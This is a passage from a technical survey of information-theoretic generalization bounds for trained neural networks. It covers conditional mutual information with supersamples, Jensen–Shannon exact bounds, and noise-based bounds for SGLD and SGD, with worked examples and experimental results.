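*Conjugate Learning Theory* also assumes a finite set of inputs and presents two bounds for trained networks. The bounds depend on how much uncertainty about the label remains once the input or the network's output is known. The paper measures this uncertainty with a generalized conditional entropy, which has a version for each loss in a broad family. For cross-entropy, it is the ordinary $H(Y|X)$.

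The first bound holds for any training set, even one that isn't an independent sample. Let $\gamma$ be the largest loss that the network can have on any possible input with any label. The population loss is then at most $\gamma$. No predictor that uses only the network's output $f(X)$ can have a lower average cross-entropy on the training set than the conditional entropy of the training labels given that output, which we can write as $H_S(Y|f(X))$. Subtracting gives

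$$L(W)-L_S(W)\;\le\;\gamma-H_S(Y|f(X)).$$

In a typical image data set, the training examples are all different, and a network that fits them well gives different outputs for images of different classes. The output then determines the training label, so the entropy term is zero and the bound is $\gamma$, the largest possible loss, which does not shrink with more data. If the network gives some label a probability of one in 10,000 on some input, $\gamma$ is at least 9.2 nats, whereas assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3 nats. The bound is tight for a network that always returns the class frequencies and so learns nothing from the image.

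*Conjugate Learning Theory* describes all terms in this bound as computable from the model and the training set, but $\gamma$ is a maximum over all possible inputs. Under the finite-input assumption, CIFAR-10 has $2^{24{,}576}$ possible inputs. A search can find inputs with a high loss, but these give only a lower limit on $\gamma$.

The other bound assumes independent sampling. It states that the gap is at least $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at most

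$$\frac{|f(\mathcal X)|\,|\mathcal Y|\,\gamma^2\,(1-\|q\|^2)}{4n\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|f(\mathcal X)|$ is the number of different outputs the network can produce, $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of labels, and $\|q\|^2$ is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible examples, which is close to zero for images. The proof writes the gap as a sum over all possible examples, each contributing its loss times the difference between its true probability and its frequency in the training set. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then brings in the number of possible examples, $|\mathcal X||\mathcal Y|$. At the end the proof replaces $|\mathcal X|$ with $|f(\mathcal X)|$, on the grounds that inputs with the same output need not count separately.

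That replacement is correct for a network fixed before the data are drawn, but not for a trained one. If the memorizing network gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9, it has two possible outputs, and $\gamma=\ln 10=2.3$ nats. According to the formula, a gap of 1 nat or more has a probability of at most 0.01 per cent. But the training loss is 0.11 nats and the population loss is 1.20 nats, so the gap is 1.1 nats practically every time. Only the version with $|\mathcal X|$ holds for trained networks, and it is vacuous with $2^{24{,}576}$ possible inputs.

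Even for a fixed network the bound is weak. Suppose the output is one of ten class labels, the loss is between 0 and 1, and $n=50{,}000$. The bound on the probability of a gap of 5 percentage points is then 20 per cent, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives $e^{-250}$. If the output consists of class probabilities and takes a million different values, it takes about 20 billion examples to bring the bound down to 5 per cent. Neither of these bounds seems informative at realistic sizes, and the experiments in *Conjugate Learning Theory* do not evaluate them. The experiments test the paper's separate account of why training reaches a low loss.

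## Bounding the gap by how well training examples can be told from unused ones

With continuous data, the trained weights can contain infinite information about the training examples. In *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) avoid this by giving an imaginary observer a list of training examples mixed with unused ones and measuring how much the weights help the observer tell them apart. Each training example adds at most one bit to this measure, however many digits it has.

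### The supersample

Draw $2n$ examples independently and arrange them in a table of $n$ pairs. This table is the supersample $\tilde S$. For each pair, flip a fair coin $U_i$ that sends one of the two examples to the training set $S$ and leaves the other unused. Train on $S$ as usual to get $W$. Finally, show the observer the table and the weights but not the coins. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, is what the weights reveal about the coins:

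$$\mathrm{CMI}=I(W;U\,|\,\tilde S).$$

The table exists only in the analysis. $S$ has the same distribution as any other training set of $n$ examples, so using the table doesn't change the expected gap.

To derive the bound, fix a table and let $G$ be the average loss on the examples that the coins mark as unused, minus the average loss on those they mark as used. Let $P$ be the joint distribution of weights and coins, and $Q$ the distribution we get if someone flips all the coins again after training. Under $P$, and averaged over tables, $G$ has the expected gap as its mean, because the unused examples are fresh. Under $Q$, each pair contributes the difference of two losses with a random sign. That contribution has mean zero and lies between $-1$ and 1 for losses in $[0,1]$, so Hoeffding's lemma gives $E_Q[e^{\lambda G}]\le e^{\lambda^2/2n}$. If $I$ is the information between weights and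 coins for this table, the variational formula of Donsker and Varadhan yields

$$E_P[G]\;\le\;\frac{I}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{2n},$$

and $\lambda=\sqrt{2nI}$ makes the right-hand side $\sqrt{2I/n}$. Averaging over tables can only help, since the square root is concave, and negative $\lambda$ covers the other direction:

$$\big|E[L(W)-L_S(W)]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n}}.$$

For the same amount of information, this bound is twice Xu and Raginsky's, because a difference of two losses has twice the range of one loss. Keeping the bound within 5 percentage points with 50,000 examples therefore requires at most 62.5 nats of information, instead of 250. However, CMI never exceeds $I(S;W)$ and can be far smaller.

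It also has a ceiling. The $n$ coins have an entropy of $n\ln 2$ nats, and nothing can reveal more about them than that, so CMI is finite for every algorithm and every kind of data. But at the ceiling the bound is $\sqrt{2\ln 2}\approx1.18$, or 118 per cent, which is vacuous. It drops below 100 per cent only when CMI is under $n/2$ nats, about 72 per cent of the maximum. (Steinke and Zakynthinou write that their bounds become non-vacuous as soon as CMI falls below $n\ln 2$. That fits a sharper bound for zero training error, but not this one.)

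The earlier threshold classifier copies one of its 50,000 training inputs and has infinite $I(S;W)$. Given the table, however, the threshold must be one of 100,000 listed numbers, so CMI is at most $\ln 100{,}000=11.5$ nats and the bound is 2.1 points, without any rounding. More generally, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that CMI is at most $k\ln(2n)$ if the output depends on only $k$ selected training examples.

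They also bound the expected squared gap by $(3\,\mathrm{CMI}+2)/n$. If CMI is 62.5 nats and there are 50,000 training examples, Markov's inequality limits the probability of a gap above 20 percentage points to 9.5 per cent.

### Two pairs by hand

Let $n=2$, and let every input have a label, 0 or 1, that was set by a coin flip. The table has the pairs $(a_0,a_1)$ and $(b_0,b_1)$, and all four inputs are different. Separate coin flips pick one input from each pair, giving one of four equally likely training sets: $\{a_0,b_0\}$, $\{a_0,b_1\}$, $\{a_1,b_0\}$ or $\{a_1,b_1\}$.

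One learner memorizes its two training inputs and their labels, and answers 0 for everything else. The observer finds the stored inputs in the table and can tell how both coins landed. CMI is therefore 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, and the bound is $\sqrt{1.39}$, or 118 per cent. The true gap is 50 points, because the training error is zero and the population error is 50 per cent.

Another learner ignores the data and always answers 0. Its weights are the same for all four training sets, so CMI and the bound are both zero. It is wrong half the time on both training examples and new ones.

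A learner that stores only the training example from the first pair reveals the outcome of one coin flip, so the CMI is 1 bit. The bound on the gap is then 83 percentage points, while the true gap is 25 points.

### From weights to predictions, losses and loss differences

For deep networks, CMI measured on the weights is usually at its maximum. After deterministic training, an observer with unlimited computing power could usually find the training set by training on all $2^n$ candidates and comparing the weights. Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues therefore show the observer only the network's predictions on the examples in the table (*Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, 2021).

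Their bound can treat one pair at a time. Let $F_i$ be the two predictions on pair $i$. Then

$$\big|E[L(W)-L_S(W)]\big|\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nE_{\tilde S}\sqrt{2\,I^{\tilde S}(F_i;U_i)},$$

where $I^{\tilde S}$ is the mutual information for one given table. They prove that larger groups of pairs never give a smaller bound, so the easiest version to compute is also the tightest.

The observer needs the predictions on both examples. The memorizing learner gives the same answer on every unused example, so those predictions alone contain no information about the coins, even though the gap is large. With training predictions alone, the bound can become too loose, because if a network fits its training set, comparing those predictions with the labels in the table often reveals the coins.

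Suppose a threshold learner stores its entire training set in the trailing digits of the threshold. The weights then reveal every coin flip, and the weight-based bound is 118 percentage points. But the learner's predictions on the table depend only on where the threshold falls among the table's inputs. Harutyunyan and colleagues show that for a class of VC dimension $d$, predictions on the whole table contain at most about $d\ln(2en/d)$ nats of information about the coin flips. For $d=1$ and 50,000 examples, that is 12.5 nats, which gives a bound of 2.2 percentage points.

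*A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI* (Hellström and Durisi, 2022) goes one step further and uses only the two losses, because the derivation depends on nothing else. If a network labels a picture of a truck "ship" when it has trained on the picture and "car" when it has not, the predictions reveal the coin but the losses do not, because the error is 1 in both cases.

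Wang and Mao (2023), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples*, keep only the difference $\Delta_i$ between the two losses in a pair. If a network gets both examples right under one outcome of the coin flip and both wrong under the other, the two losses determine the outcome, but $\Delta_i$ is zero in both cases, so the pair adds nothing to the gap.

Given the table, each quantity is a function of the one before it: weights determine predictions, predictions determine losses, and losses determine their difference. By the data-processing inequality,

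$$I(\Delta_i;U_i|\tilde S)\le I(\text{losses}_i;U_i|\tilde S)\le I(F_i;U_i|\tilde S)\le I(W;U_i|\tilde S).$$

Wang and Mao also consider an observer who does not see the table. Because the coins are independent of the table, the chain rule gives $I(\Delta_i;U_i)\le I(\Delta_i;U_i|\tilde S)$, and the square-root bound holds with the smaller quantity.

These changes also make the bound easier to compute. For an error rate, $\Delta_i$ can only be $-1$, 0 or 1, and the coin has two values, so there are six combinations. One can train repeatedly with new coin flips and count how often each combination occurs. Counting doesn't work for 1.6 million weights, because they almost never take the same values twice.

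However, counts from few runs overstate the information. For example, if two yes-or-no predictions vary freely from run to run and are independent of the coin, chance imbalances in the counts after 30 runs are enough to produce a bound of roughly 30 points.

Harutyunyan and colleagues have another result for deterministic training that needs no such counts. Suppose that replacing a training example changes the network's $d$ outputs on that example by $\beta$ in root mean square, and that the loss changes by at most $\gamma$ times as much. They add noise to the outputs, only within the proof, and bound the gap by $2^{3/2}d^{1/4}\sqrt{\gamma\beta}$. With $d=10$, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0.001$, that is 16 points. A direct argument that doesn't use information gives a much smaller bound. The expected gap is the average change in the loss on an example when we replace that example in the training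 set, so it is at most $\gamma\beta$, or 0.1 points.

### Faster rates near zero training error

The square root is costly when the information is small. Steinke and Zakynthinou remove it at the price of doubling the training loss:

$$E[L(W)]\;\le\;2\,E[L_S(W)]+\frac{3\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n}.$$

Hellström and Durisi improve on this in two ways. Let $\bar I$ be the average of $I(\text{losses}_i;U_i|\tilde S)$ over the pairs. If the training loss is zero, the expected population loss is at most $\bar I/\ln 2$. Otherwise they use the KL divergence between two bits, $d(p\|q)=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$, and prove

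$$d\!\left(E[L_S(W)]\;\Big\|\;\tfrac12E[L_S(W)]+\tfrac12E[L(W)]\right)\le\bar I.$$

The second argument is the loss one would find on the "training" examples after flipping the coins again. One then solves for the largest population loss that satisfies the inequality.

Suppose the information averages 0.01 nats per pair for both weights and losses. With zero training error, the square-root bound on the population error is 14.1 per cent, the bound of Steinke and Zakynthinou is 3.0 per cent, and the KL bound is 2.0 per cent. The bound specific to zero training error gives 1.4 per cent. With a training error of 5 per cent, the first three bounds become 19.1, 13.0 and 12.4 per cent, so the second and third lose most of their advantage over the square-root bound.

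For error rates and zero training error, Wang and Mao replace the inequality with an equation. Whenever the network gets exactly one example of a pair wrong, it must be the unused one, and the observer learns the coin. When it gets both right, the observer learns nothing. The first case occurs with a probability equal to the expected population error, so

$$E[L(W)]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{I(\Delta_i;U_i)}{\ln 2}.$$

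We can check this on the memorizing learner. In a quarter of the pairs, both labels are 0 and the predictions are the same whichever example the learner stored. In all other pairs, the predictions reveal the coin's outcome to an observer with the table, so they contain 0.75 bits per pair on average. The same is true of the losses and their differences. Without the table, the observer learns the outcome only when the unused example has label 1, which gives an average of 0.5 bits per pair.

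| What the observer sees | Bits per pair | Square-root bound | Bound for zero training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table and weights | 1 | 118% | 100% |
| Table and predictions, losses or loss differences | 0.75 | 102% | 75% |
| Loss differences without the table | 0.5 | 83% | 50% |

(The square-root bounds here average the information over tables before taking the root.) The last entry equals the true gap.

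### The exact formula with Jensen–Shannon divergence

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Exactly Tight Information-theoretic Generalization Bounds via Binary Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, extend the equation to any training error. They look at a single loss, $\ell_{i0}$, on the first example of each pair. If the coin sends this example to the training set, its average loss is the expected training loss $p$. Otherwise its average loss is the expected population loss $q$. The binary Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both with their midpoint $m=(p+q)/2$:

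$$d_{JS}(p\|q)=\tfrac12d(p\|m)+\tfrac12d(q\|m)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nI(\ell_{i0};U_i).$$

For error rates, the bound becomes an equality if training treats all positions in the training set alike, as it does with random shuffling. If the training error $p$ is also no greater than the population error $q$, then $p$ and the information together determine $q$ exactly. For the memorizing learner, $p=0$ and the information is 0.216 nats per pair, so $q$ must be 0.5.

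The equality follows from the definition of mutual information. The loss is a bit that equals 1 with probability $p$ or $q$, depending on a fair coin, so its information about the coin is $h(m)-\frac12h(p)-\frac12h(q)$, where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a bit that equals 1 with probability $p$. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Computing it requires knowing how often the network errs on unused examples, which is the population error $q$. "Exactly tight" is therefore correct, but the formula computes the information from $q$ and then recovers $q$ from it, which gives no independent reason for $q$ to be small.

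Dong and colleagues also state a version with total variation in place of KL divergence, which makes this clear. For two bits, total variation is the difference between their probabilities of being 1, so the theorem reduces to an identity with the gap on both sides.

The inequality is more informative when one can limit the information by other means. For weights, Dong and colleagues show that the observer needs to know only one example of the pair, and that knowing one instead of both never increases the information. For example, a learner that sees a single fair bit and then always predicts that bit has a gap of 50 points. With both examples known, its weights contain 0.347 nats about the coin, and the square-root bound is 83 points. With one example known, they contain 0.216 nats, and the bound through $d_{JS}$ is exactly 50 points. With neither known, they contain no information about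 the coin, so the bound must still condition on at least one example.

Losses that can take any value between 0 and 1 need an extra step. Suppose every training example has a loss of 0.30 and every unused one a loss of 0.31. A single loss is then enough to determine the coin flip, and the bound on the population loss is 1. Dong and colleagues replace each loss with a random bit that equals 1 with probability equal to the loss. This preserves the average losses, but a single bit no longer determines the coin flip, and the bound becomes 0.31. The same method recovers the gap in a convex problem where earlier information bounds stay large even though the gap vanishes. Their version for unbounded losses requires $p\le q$ at every level of the loss, a condition they note may fail in practice. All of their results concern averages over training sets.

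### How many examples to leave out

Training uses half of the supersample, but *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, May 2026) lets this proportion vary. It divides $n+m$ examples into $k$ equal blocks and randomly leaves $m/k$ examples in each block out of training. When $m=k=n$, the blocks are the familiar pairs. When $m=k=1$, the observer has to find the one example that training did not use.

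As $m$ grows, the list helps the observer less because it contains more unused examples. If there are finitely many possible weight settings, CMI approaches ordinary mutual information as $m$ tends to infinity. Lu and colleagues recover the bound of Xu and Raginsky for $k=1$ and the single-example bound of Bu and colleagues for $k=n$, which makes the two bounds opposite extremes of one family.

Leaving out one example takes the least computation, since there are $n+1$ cases instead of $2^n$, but its bound is $\frac{n+1}{n}\sqrt{I/2}$, where $I$ is the information about which example is missing. With 50,000 examples this can reach about 230 per cent, so Lu and colleagues overstate the case when they describe CMI bounds as always non-vacuous. In one of their examples, the learner estimates the mean of random bits that equal 1 with probability 0.4, with squared error as the loss. Anyone who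 knows all $n+1$ bits can tell from the average of the other $n$ whether the missing one is 0 or 1. The bound therefore approaches about 0.58 as $n$ grows, while the true gap is $0.48/n$. With larger values of $m$, the bound shrinks as $n$ grows.

Their other examples estimate the mean of a Gaussian. When one in every three examples is left out, their bound is smaller than both the pair-based bound for weights and the bound of Bu and colleagues. They also extend the Jensen–Shannon equation to every $m$ by giving the training loss the weight $n/(n+m)$ in the midpoint, and the result is an identity for the same reason as before. The work contains no neural networks, so it remains open whether a different $m$ would help with them.

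### Experiments on neural networks

Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network with about 200,000 weights to tell the digits 4 and 9 apart in MNIST, using a fixed random seed. The prediction bound was informative with as few as 75 training examples. Making the layers four times as wide, which raised the number of weights to about 3 million, hardly changed the results. With 4,000 examples, the gap was about 1 point.

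For CIFAR-10, they took ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on up to 20,000 images. The prediction bound was about three times the gap at every training set size. They also trained with SGLD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent that adds Gaussian noise at every step, and compared their bound with one that Negrea and co-workers designed for such training. The table gives the values for 20,000 images in percentage points.

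| Training of ResNet-50 | True gap | Bound from predictions | Bound from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent, 40 epochs | 5 | 16 | vacuous |
| SGLD, after one epoch | 2 | about 10 | about 45 |

A limit of 16 points is a strong result for a network of this size, but it covers only the further training, since the weights from ImageNet were fixed beforehand. It also requires labels for the unused half of the supersample.

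Early in training on MNIST with SGLD, the prediction bound was large although there was hardly any gap, and the bound of Negrea and co-workers was smaller until epoch 12. Estimation error is probably part of the reason. Dong and colleagues replicated these experiments with 150 training runs on MNIST (5 supersamples with 30 sets of coin flips each) and 80 on CIFAR-10 (2 supersamples with 40 each). Estimating the information separately for every pair leaves only a few dozen observations per estimate. Dong and colleagues instead pooled the counts over all pairs, and report that the overestimate in the early epochs disappeared.

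Hellström and Durisi found their KL bound tighter than the square-root and linear bounds in some of their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Wang and Mao then improved on it for both data sets with bounds that give less weight to training errors. On synthetic Gaussian data, they were able to run a linear classifier 5,000 times for each training-set size. When the classes were separable, one of their bounds almost equalled the true gap. With ten overlapping classes, the training error was high, the KL bound was always vacuous, and only the square-root bound for loss differences without the table stayed below 100 per cent at every size.

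Dong and colleagues compared their formula with these bounds and with three from Wang and Mao's *Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information* (2024). They call those three "oracle" bounds, and the expressions they evaluate contain the true gap. The Jensen–Shannon values matched the measured gap in every setting: 5,000 runs on Gaussian data, the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with and without SGLD noise, and MNIST with up to 15 per cent of the labels flipped. The identity predicts this match for error rates. An earlier Wang and Mao bound, computed from single losses, was almost as close for error rates but clearly further off when the loss was cross-entropy cut off at 1.

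## Controlling the information during stochastic gradient descent

To apply Xu and Raginsky's bound to a training procedure, we need a limit on $I(S;W)$ for the weights that the procedure returns. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks a small batch of training examples, computes the gradient of their average loss, moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) also adds fresh Gaussian noise at every step:

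$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta_t\,g_t+\xi_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient on the batch $B_t$, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, and $\xi_t$ is noise with standard deviation $\rho_t$ in each of the $d$ weights. This noise limits how much information the weights can gain about the data in one step.

### One noisy channel per step

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, turn this into a bound under two assumptions. The first is that the gradient's length never exceeds some constant $G$, whatever the weights and the batch. The second is that the choice of examples does not depend on the current weights, which rules out picking examples because the network still gets them wrong.

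The final weights are part of the path $W_1,\dots,W_T$, and the training set affects the path only through the batches. The data-processing inequality and the chain rule therefore give

$$I(S;W_T)\;\le\;I(B_1,\dots,B_T;W_1,\dots,W_T)\;=\;\sum_{t=1}^T I(W_t;B_t\,|\,W_{t-1}).$$

The last step works because, once $W_{t-1}$ is known, $W_t$ depends only on the current batch and the fresh noise.

Each term describes a Gaussian channel. The signal is the gradient step $-\eta_t g_t$, and a receiver who knows $W_{t-1}$ sees it with noise added. The mean squared length of what arrives is at most $\eta_t^2G^2+d\rho_t^2$. For a given mean squared length, a Gaussian has the largest possible entropy, so we can take that entropy and subtract the entropy of the noise:

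$$I(W_t;B_t\,|\,W_{t-1})\;\le\;\frac d2\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\eta_t^2G^2}{d\rho_t^2}\right)\;\le\;\frac{\eta_t^2G^2}{2\rho_t^2}.$$

Summing over the steps and inserting the result into Xu and Raginsky's bound yields

$$\big|E[L(W_T)-L_S(W_T)]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{\eta_t^2G^2}{\rho_t^2}}.$$

Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, gradients have length at most 10, and the noise has standard deviation 0.1 per weight. Each step then moves the weights by at most 0.1, not counting the noise, and contributes at most $0.1^2/(2\times0.1^2)=0.5$ nats of information. With 50,000 examples and batches of 100, an epoch (one pass over the data) takes 500 steps. For an error rate, the bound grows as follows.

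| Steps | Epochs | Limit on the information (nats) | Bound on the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 250 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 100 | 25,000 | 50 |
| 200,000 | 400 | 100,000 | 100 |

The bound grows only with the square root of the training time, but the noise in the example is far larger than the gradient steps. The example sets the noise variance equal to the learning rate, which Pensia and colleagues describe as common for SGLD. In the small Inception network, the noise added in one step would have a length of about 128, compared with 0.1 for the gradient step. After one epoch, the noise would have moved each weight by about 2.2, while initial weights are typically a few hundredths in size. With this much noise, I(S;W) would be small because the network could hardly learn anything.

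Experiments use far less noise. The variance is usually written as $2\eta/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, so the convention above corresponds to $\beta=2$. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019) let $\beta$ rise to 55,000 in most of their experiments. In the example, setting $\beta$ to 55,000 lowers the noise to 0.0006 per weight and raises the limit to 13,750 nats per step. The bound then passes 100 points at the eighth step.

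A falling learning rate slows the growth of the bound. If $\eta_t=1/t$ and the noise variance again equals the learning rate, the bound is about 6 points after 500 steps and 7.7 after 50,000. But by then the learning rate is 0.00002 and training has practically stopped.

Because the proof limits the information in the whole path, the guarantee also holds for an average of the weights along the path, or any other function of the path. The drawback is that the bound counts all the information the weights ever contained about the training data, even if later noise has erased it.

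Bu and colleagues apply their single-example bound to SGLD, so each example contributes to the bound only at the steps that use it. With a constant learning rate and one example per step, the bound has the same value as before. With $\eta_t$ proportional to $1/t$, this approach removes a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln n}$, as Negrea and colleagues point out. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) repeats both derivations and notes that the mutual information at a given step hardly improves.

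### Measured gradients in place of the worst case

The constant $G$ has to cover all possible weights and inputs. For deep networks it is enormous and can be infinite. Negrea and colleagues replace it with a quantity measurable during training.

They set one training example aside at random and construct a prior from the other $n-1$ examples and the order of the batches. The prior predicts each step. If the batch does not contain the missing example, the prediction is exact apart from the noise, and the KL divergence for that step is zero. If the batch does contain it, the prior fills in the average gradient of the known examples. Let $e_t$ be the resulting error in the predicted batch gradient, which they call the incoherence. The step then adds

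$$\frac{\eta_t^2\,\|e_t\|^2}{2\rho_t^2}$$

to the KL divergence. (Their theorem has half this value, apparently by a slip, since it doesn't match the noise variance they state.) For losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most the average of $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the sum over all steps.

In the example above, the missing example appears in one batch per epoch and makes up a hundredth of it. If its gradient differs from the average by 10, then $\|e_t\|=0.1$. The bound is 0.5 points after one epoch instead of 5, and 5 points after a hundred epochs instead of 50. At $\beta=55{,}000$ it is still 83 points after one epoch. The actual value depends on how quickly the gradients shrink as the network fits its examples, which a worst-case constant does not reflect. In experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the squared incoherence was 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared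 gradient norm.

The noise level remains a compromise between a small generalization gap and a low training error. Negrea and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST with two noise schedules. After five epochs, the run with less noise had a training error of 3.21 per cent and a gap of 0.9 points, while the run with more noise had an error of 5.18 per cent and a gap of 0.16 points. More noise narrowed the gap and tightened the bound, but the network performed worse on new data.

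Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information*, remove another source of looseness. In the previous bound, an example adds to the total every time training uses it, even if earlier steps have already revealed it. In their supersample, the observer already knows $n-1$ training examples and has two candidates for the remaining one. The weights can therefore reveal only which candidate was used, which is at most one bit, or 0.69 nats, however long training lasts.

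Their prior watches the path and keeps updating its guess about which candidate training uses. Let $\theta_t$ be the weight it gives to the correct one, and $\zeta_t$ the difference between the two candidates' gradients. For full-batch training, where every step uses all $n$ examples, a step adds

$$\frac{\eta_t^2\,\|\zeta_t\|^2\,(1-\theta_t)^2}{2\rho_t^2\,n^2}.$$

If the two gradients differ a lot, the step adds more to the bound but also makes the candidates easier to tell apart. Once $\theta_t$ is close to 1, further steps add almost nothing to the bound.

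The table gives results at the end of training, in per cent or percentage points. For comparison, Haghifam and colleagues computed the incoherence bound and a bound by Li, Luo and Qiao that uses gradient norms.

| Data and network | Training error | True gap | Bound from gradient norms | Bound from incoherence | Bound with updated guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.3 | 0.9 | 600 | 68 | 45 |
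| MNIST, convolutional | 2.6 | 0.6 | 245 | 21 | 17 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 8.0 | 3.7 | 599 | 83 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 9.4 | 32.9 | 20,754 | 4,113 | 72 |

Optimizing the rule for updating the guess lowered the last column further, to 63 points for CIFAR-10 and 13 for the convolutional network on MNIST. The improvement is largest where the network overfits most. On CIFAR-10, the guess was practically certain after 600 steps, and the bound is about twice the gap. On MNIST, the convolutional network behaves so similarly on both candidates that the guess was only slightly better than chance, and the bound is about thirty times the gap. The bounds are valid and informative, but they are much larger than the gap for networks that generalize well.

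### Noise that exists only in the proof

Most practitioners train without added noise. As $\rho_t$ goes to zero, the limit from the Gaussian channel goes to infinity, and Pensia and colleagues note that for plain SGD the mutual information itself would be infinite. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, get around this by adding the noise only in the analysis. Alongside the real weights $W_t$ they define a second path,

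$$\tilde W_t=\tilde W_{t-1}-\eta_t\,g_t+\xi_t,$$

where $g_t$ is still the gradient at the real weights. The second path therefore ends at $\tilde W_T=W_T+N$, where $N$ is the sum of all the noise. SGD itself runs exactly as before.

The expected gap of the real network splits into the gap of the noisy one and a penalty:

$$E[L(W_T)-L_S(W_T)]=E[L(\tilde W_T)-L_S(\tilde W_T)]+E\big[L_S(\tilde W_T)-L_S(W_T)\big]-E\big[L(\tilde W_T)-L(W_T)\big].$$

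The last two terms are the amounts by which noise raises the training loss and the population loss. If it raises both equally, the penalty is zero.

The first term on the right is the gap of a network with noise, so the information bound applies. The channel argument needs a change, however, because the noisy weights do not reveal at which real weights SGD computed its gradient. Neu and colleagues compare the run with an imaginary one on fresh data that has reached the same noisy weights through different noise. They obtain

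$$\big|E[L(W_T)-L_S(W_T)]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{4\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{\eta_t^2}{\rho_t^2}\,E[V_t+\Gamma_t]}\;+\;|\text{penalty}|.$$

$V_t$ is the expected squared distance between the batch gradient and the population gradient. $\Gamma_t$ measures how much the population gradient changes if one adds the noise accumulated so far to the weights.

Since the noise is imaginary, one can choose its level after training, as long as the level does not depend on the particular run. With SGLD, one has to choose the level before training, and the choice changes the network. Imaginary noise does not harm the training loss as SGLD's noise does, but the harm appears instead as $\Gamma_t$ and the penalty.

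For smooth losses, Neu and colleagues also work out how the bound shrinks for single-pass SGD with small batches. At a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, a standard choice, they can't derive a bound that goes to zero. At $1/n$ the bound falls like $n^{-1/3}$, but then all $n$ steps together move the weights by at most about the length of one gradient. They report no experiments and describe the work as a first step. The theorem doesn't explain why SGD would follow a path on which the gradients vary little and the final loss is insensitive to noise.

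### Flat minima and the level of the noise

$\Gamma_t$ is a problem because the imaginary noise keeps accumulating even when the real weights have settled. In *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, Wang and Mao (2021) eliminate $\Gamma_t$ by comparing each batch gradient with a fixed vector that does not depend on the noise, namely an average gradient over training runs. The batch gradient's expected squared distance from this vector, $\hat V_t$, is generally somewhat larger than $V_t$, but it also becomes small as training converges.

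They also simplify the penalty. If noise does not lower the population loss, which is plausible near a minimum, the penalty is at most the rise in the training loss. For small noise of constant level $\rho$, this rise is about $\frac12T\rho^2h$, where $h$ is the sum of the curvatures of the loss over all weight directions. A minimum with small $h$ is called flat. Raising $\rho$ reduces the information term but increases the penalty, and the best compromise gives

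$$E[L(W_T)-L_S(W_T)]\;\le\;\frac32\left(\frac{\sigma^2\,T\,h}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t^2\,\hat V_t\right)^{1/3}.$$

Suppose the loss is between 0 and 1, and training uses 50,000 examples and 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, with batch gradients that deviate by 0.1. With $h=100$, the best noise level is about 0.0007 per weight and step, and the bound is 0.35, compared with 0.16 for $h=10$. If nothing else changes, training four times as long makes the bound 2.5 times larger, so it grows faster than the SGLD bound.

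Wang and Mao found that their information term was much smaller than that of Neu and colleagues for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They also found that the spread of the gradients fell and then rose during training, and the low point seemed to mark where the network began to memorize its examples. Clipping the gradients to limit this spread reduced memorization. Another method, which they derived from the bound, minimizes the average loss over noisy copies of the weights, and it performed about as well as the best regularizers of the time. These results are useful for training even if the bound is loose.

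However, the bound does not follow the true gap well. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, evaluated it for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. Smaller batches reduced the gap but increased the bound. The penalty moved in roughly the right direction, but the information term increased because gradients from small batches vary more.

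Their own bound adds a second imaginary change. Before adding noise, they shift the final weights by a vector $A$ that may depend on everything in the run, including the training data. Let $D$ be the difference between the run's total movement, from initial to final weights, and the average movement over all runs. The bound is then

$$E[L(W_T)-L_S(W_T)]\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n\rho^2T}\,E\|D+A\|^2}\;+\;\text{penalty for shift and noise}.$$

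Choosing $A$ close to $-D$ makes runs on different training sets end in similar places, which removes information. This raises the loss only slightly if the runs differ mainly in flat directions. A difference of 1 in a direction with curvature 0.001 changes the loss as much as a difference of 0.01 in a direction with curvature 10. The theory therefore relates good generalization to flatness in the directions where the trained weights vary most, not just to flatness overall.

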